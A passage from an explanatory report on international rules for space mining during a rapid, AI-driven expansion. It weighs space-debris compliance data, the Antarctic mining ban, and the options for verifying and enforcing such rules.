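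The doubt is reasonable, but it applies to some rules more than others. A detailed royalty scale from 2027 would probably be useless in an economy a thousand times larger, but a rule that no state may own a celestial body would still make sense. Forethought also suggests adding a clause to any new agreement that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international consent. It expects little opposition because no government has such plans. But that also means the promise would be weak evidence of how governments would behave once they had probes capable of the journey.

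### What weak rules can still do

Some supporters of early rules expect them to help others react to whoever leads the expansion, rather than to restrain the leader directly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, if an exclusive grab for resources clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

In 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia and Indonesia, claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Positions in this orbit are valuable because satellites there stay over one spot on the Earth. The spacefaring states replied that the Outer Space Treaty ruled out such claims and kept launching, and the claims failed. But the claimants were weak and the objectors strong, so the episode is little evidence of whether the rule would restrain strong states when weak ones object.

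Countries would have to respond to a breach quickly. Suppose two countries have space industries of equal size and agree that neither industry will more than double each year. One country's industry secretly doubles every six months instead. It will be twice the size of its rival's after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. If other countries can respond effectively only while the gap is no more than twofold, they have a year to notice the breach, agree that it is one and act.

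A clear rule would shorten the middle step. If a safety zone may extend no more than 500 metres from a machine, a zone of 5 kilometres is clearly a breach. If the zone must only be "reasonable", debate over whether it is a breach could take the whole year. The Accords and the building blocks both use such flexible tests, which suit a new industry but would make it hard to identify a breach quickly.

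Forethought is fairly hopeful that breaches would be detected, because power stations and factories are visible and take time to build. Each side could therefore respond to a breach with one of its own, which gives both a reason to comply. This works best when the sides stay roughly equal. A country that expects to be eight times larger in three years may not be deterred by retaliation in the fourth year.

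### Compliance with the space debris guidelines

Guidelines on space debris are the closest test of how non-binding rules work in space. Under the 2007 UN guidelines, which COPUOS agreed by consensus, operators should not leave dead satellites in the busiest orbits for long. Companion guidelines from the main space agencies set a limit of 25 years for low orbits. In the geostationary region, operators should move old satellites a few hundred kilometres higher.

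The European Space Agency published compliance figures for the 2010s in *The current state of space debris* (2020). Of the geostationary satellites that reached the end of their lives, 85 to 100 per cent attempted to comply, depending on the year, and 60 to 90 per cent succeeded. Of the satellites in low orbits that were too high to fall back on their own within 25 years, only 15 to 30 per cent attempted to comply, and in most years 5 to 20 per cent succeeded.

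Geostationary and low-orbit operators had the same kind of guideline, with no legal force, so self-interest is the most likely explanation for the difference between them. A geostationary operator usually wants to put a new satellite in the same valuable position, and moving the old one out of the way takes only about three months' worth of fuel. An operator in low orbit has to use fuel, or carry extra equipment, to reduce a risk that falls mostly on others.

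Compliance has since improved in some areas. The agency's 2025 report found that about 90 per cent of rocket bodies in low orbits were leaving within the 25-year limit. Better engines and stricter national licences have contributed, so the improvement is not due to the guidelines alone.

National law can also turn a guideline into a rule with a penalty. In 2023 the US Federal Communications Commission imposed what the Stanford Emerging Technology Review calls the first-ever fine for improper satellite disposal. Dish Network paid $150,000 because it had raised an old satellite only about 120 kilometres, instead of the 300 promised in its licence plan. A fine of that size would be 0.15 per cent of the ice-mining company's invented annual profit of $100 million.

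Governments have broken the guidelines more dramatically than companies have. Under one guideline, states should not deliberately destroy spacecraft if this would create long-lived debris. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces. Other governments condemned the test, but Russia paid no compensation. Officials from several space agencies told Sandler that they weigh costs and benefits when deciding how far to follow newer UN guidelines on sustainable space activities.

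The record suggests that mining states would follow non-binding principles when compliance was useful to them or required little sacrifice, for example in announcing where their machines will land. It gives little reason to expect a leading state to give up a rich deposit to comply with one.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Antarctica is the best evidence for agreeing on rules early. In 1988, after six years of talks, the states active there adopted a convention that would have allowed regulated mining. Australia and France refused to sign it the following year, and it never entered into force. In October 1991 the same group of states adopted the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol entered into force in 1998, and nobody has mined in Antarctica.

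The ban has outlasted a large shift in power. China's economy has grown more than tenfold in real terms since 1991, and China still complies. The ban is also harder to leave than any of the space texts. It has no expiry date, although many people think it ends in 2048. From that year a state may ask for a conference to review the protocol, but the parties cannot lift the ban unless a binding regime for mining replaces it. If a conference approves a change that does not enter into force within three years, a state may give notice to withdraw, which takes effect two years later. Withdrawal therefore takes at least five years from the conference, compared with one year under the Outer Space Treaty.

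However, nobody has had a strong reason to break the ban. Ice more than a kilometre thick covers most of the land, and companies can get the same minerals more cheaply elsewhere. Some observers suspect that Russian surveys for oil and gas in Antarctic waters are prospecting, though Russia describes the work as scientific. The protocol has therefore survived a change in who is powerful, but it has not yet been tested by a change in what mining would be worth. A rapid expansion into space would bring both changes.

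The Antarctic talks also suggest that bans are easier to agree on than licensing systems. The states spent six years negotiating a system for licensing mines and then abandoned it, but they agreed on a ban in less than three. A ban needs no royalty rates or site allocations, and any mine is evidence of a breach. A general ban on space mining has no chance now that the United States and others have legalised it. Narrow bans, for example on dismantling a moon or claiming a planet around another star, are more plausible because they would cost today's companies nothing.

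### What verification would need

To check compliance with a mining rule, other states would have to know where each operation is, how much it extracts and where the material goes. The existing texts rely mainly on governments to report this themselves. The Moon Agreement is the most demanding. It requires reports every thirty days on missions lasting more than sixty days, though after six months only significant additions are required. The building blocks that Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted would also leave each state to monitor harm caused by its own operators.

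The present system is already short of staff and money. Martinez reports that the UN's space office is struggling to keep its registration information on space objects up to date. An industry that doubled every year would add as many objects each year as in all previous years combined.

Photographs from orbit could help monitor mining. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can show details about half a metre across. A NASA camera on a South Korean orbiter photographs dark polar craters by the faint light reflected from their surroundings, at about 1.7 metres per pixel. To extract 1,000 tonnes of water a year from soil with 5 per cent ice, the Luxembourg company would have to dig up 20,000 tonnes of soil. Digging one metre deep would clear an area nearly the size of two football pitches, which would be easily visible in the camera's images.

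The picture would not show how much ice the soil contained. If the soil was 3 to 7 per cent ice, the same pit could have yielded anywhere from 600 to 1,400 tonnes. Enforcing a royalty or quota would therefore require meters on the plant or visits by inspectors.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty allows such visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Moon Agreement drops that condition and lets a party ask another state, or the UN, for help with an inspection. The building blocks would also allow visits, but would take account of the operator's intellectual property. By comparison, the Antarctic Treaty gives observers from its main parties access to all areas at any time.

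These rights help only a state that can reach the site or find someone to take it there. Article XII also does not mention stations in open space, which would matter in an AI-driven expansion. It gives no state a right to inspect a data centre orbiting the Earth or a solar collector orbiting the Sun.

Human inspectors could not keep up with fast growth. If the number of mines started at ten and doubled every year, there would be 10,240 after ten years. Robots would have to carry out most inspections, and states would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could make it easier to verify agreements without exposing secrets. States would need to test such systems together beforehand, because a government accused of cheating would have a strong motive to dispute the findings.

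As long as an industry in space depends on Earth, states could also watch what it imports. Rockets leave from a limited number of sites, and early-warning satellites can detect the launches. A lunar factory that could not make its own chips would have to keep ordering them. Counting chips and cargo would be much easier than counting robots on the Moon, but this method would stop being useful once the factory could supply itself.

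### What enforcement would need

Someone would first have to decide that a breach had occurred, and the parties to the Outer Space Treaty have no regular meeting at which to do this. Sandler proposes a Conference of the Parties, like those under climate and other treaties, which could agree on what terms such as "appropriation" mean without an amendment that parliaments would have to ratify. This would be quicker than writing a new treaty, but it would still depend on agreement, and a leading state in breach would be unlikely to vote for a definition that its own actions violated.

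The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them, so other states would probably have to act on their own. Under general international law, a state injured by the breach of a legal duty may suspend some of its own obligations towards the offender, in proportion to the harm. Ignoring non-binding principles does not give other states this right, which is a practical reason to prefer a treaty. They could respond only in ways that are lawful anyway, such as ending a joint mission or refusing an export licence.

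Compensation would be harder to obtain. Sandler points out that states have no agreed standard of care for operators in space, which makes it essentially impossible to prove fault under the Liability Convention. A standard for mines could at least specify how far apart machines must work and how operators must control dust, so that a victim could measure the other side's conduct against it.

Companies are easier to punish than states as long as they have offices, bank accounts and customers on Earth. Their home government can fine them or withdraw their licences, and other governments can close their markets to them. As on the seabed, though, this pressure works only on an operator that needs those markets.

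The most effective sanction might be to cut off supplies. If lunar factories still needed chips and spare parts from several countries, those countries could stop or at least slow an expansion that broke the rules. They would lose that power as the factories became self-sufficient. An offender whose industry doubled every year would grow almost threefold during a six-month consultation and a further year of talks about sanctions. States that wanted to use this leverage would therefore have to agree in advance which breaches would lead to a cut-off and who would confirm them.
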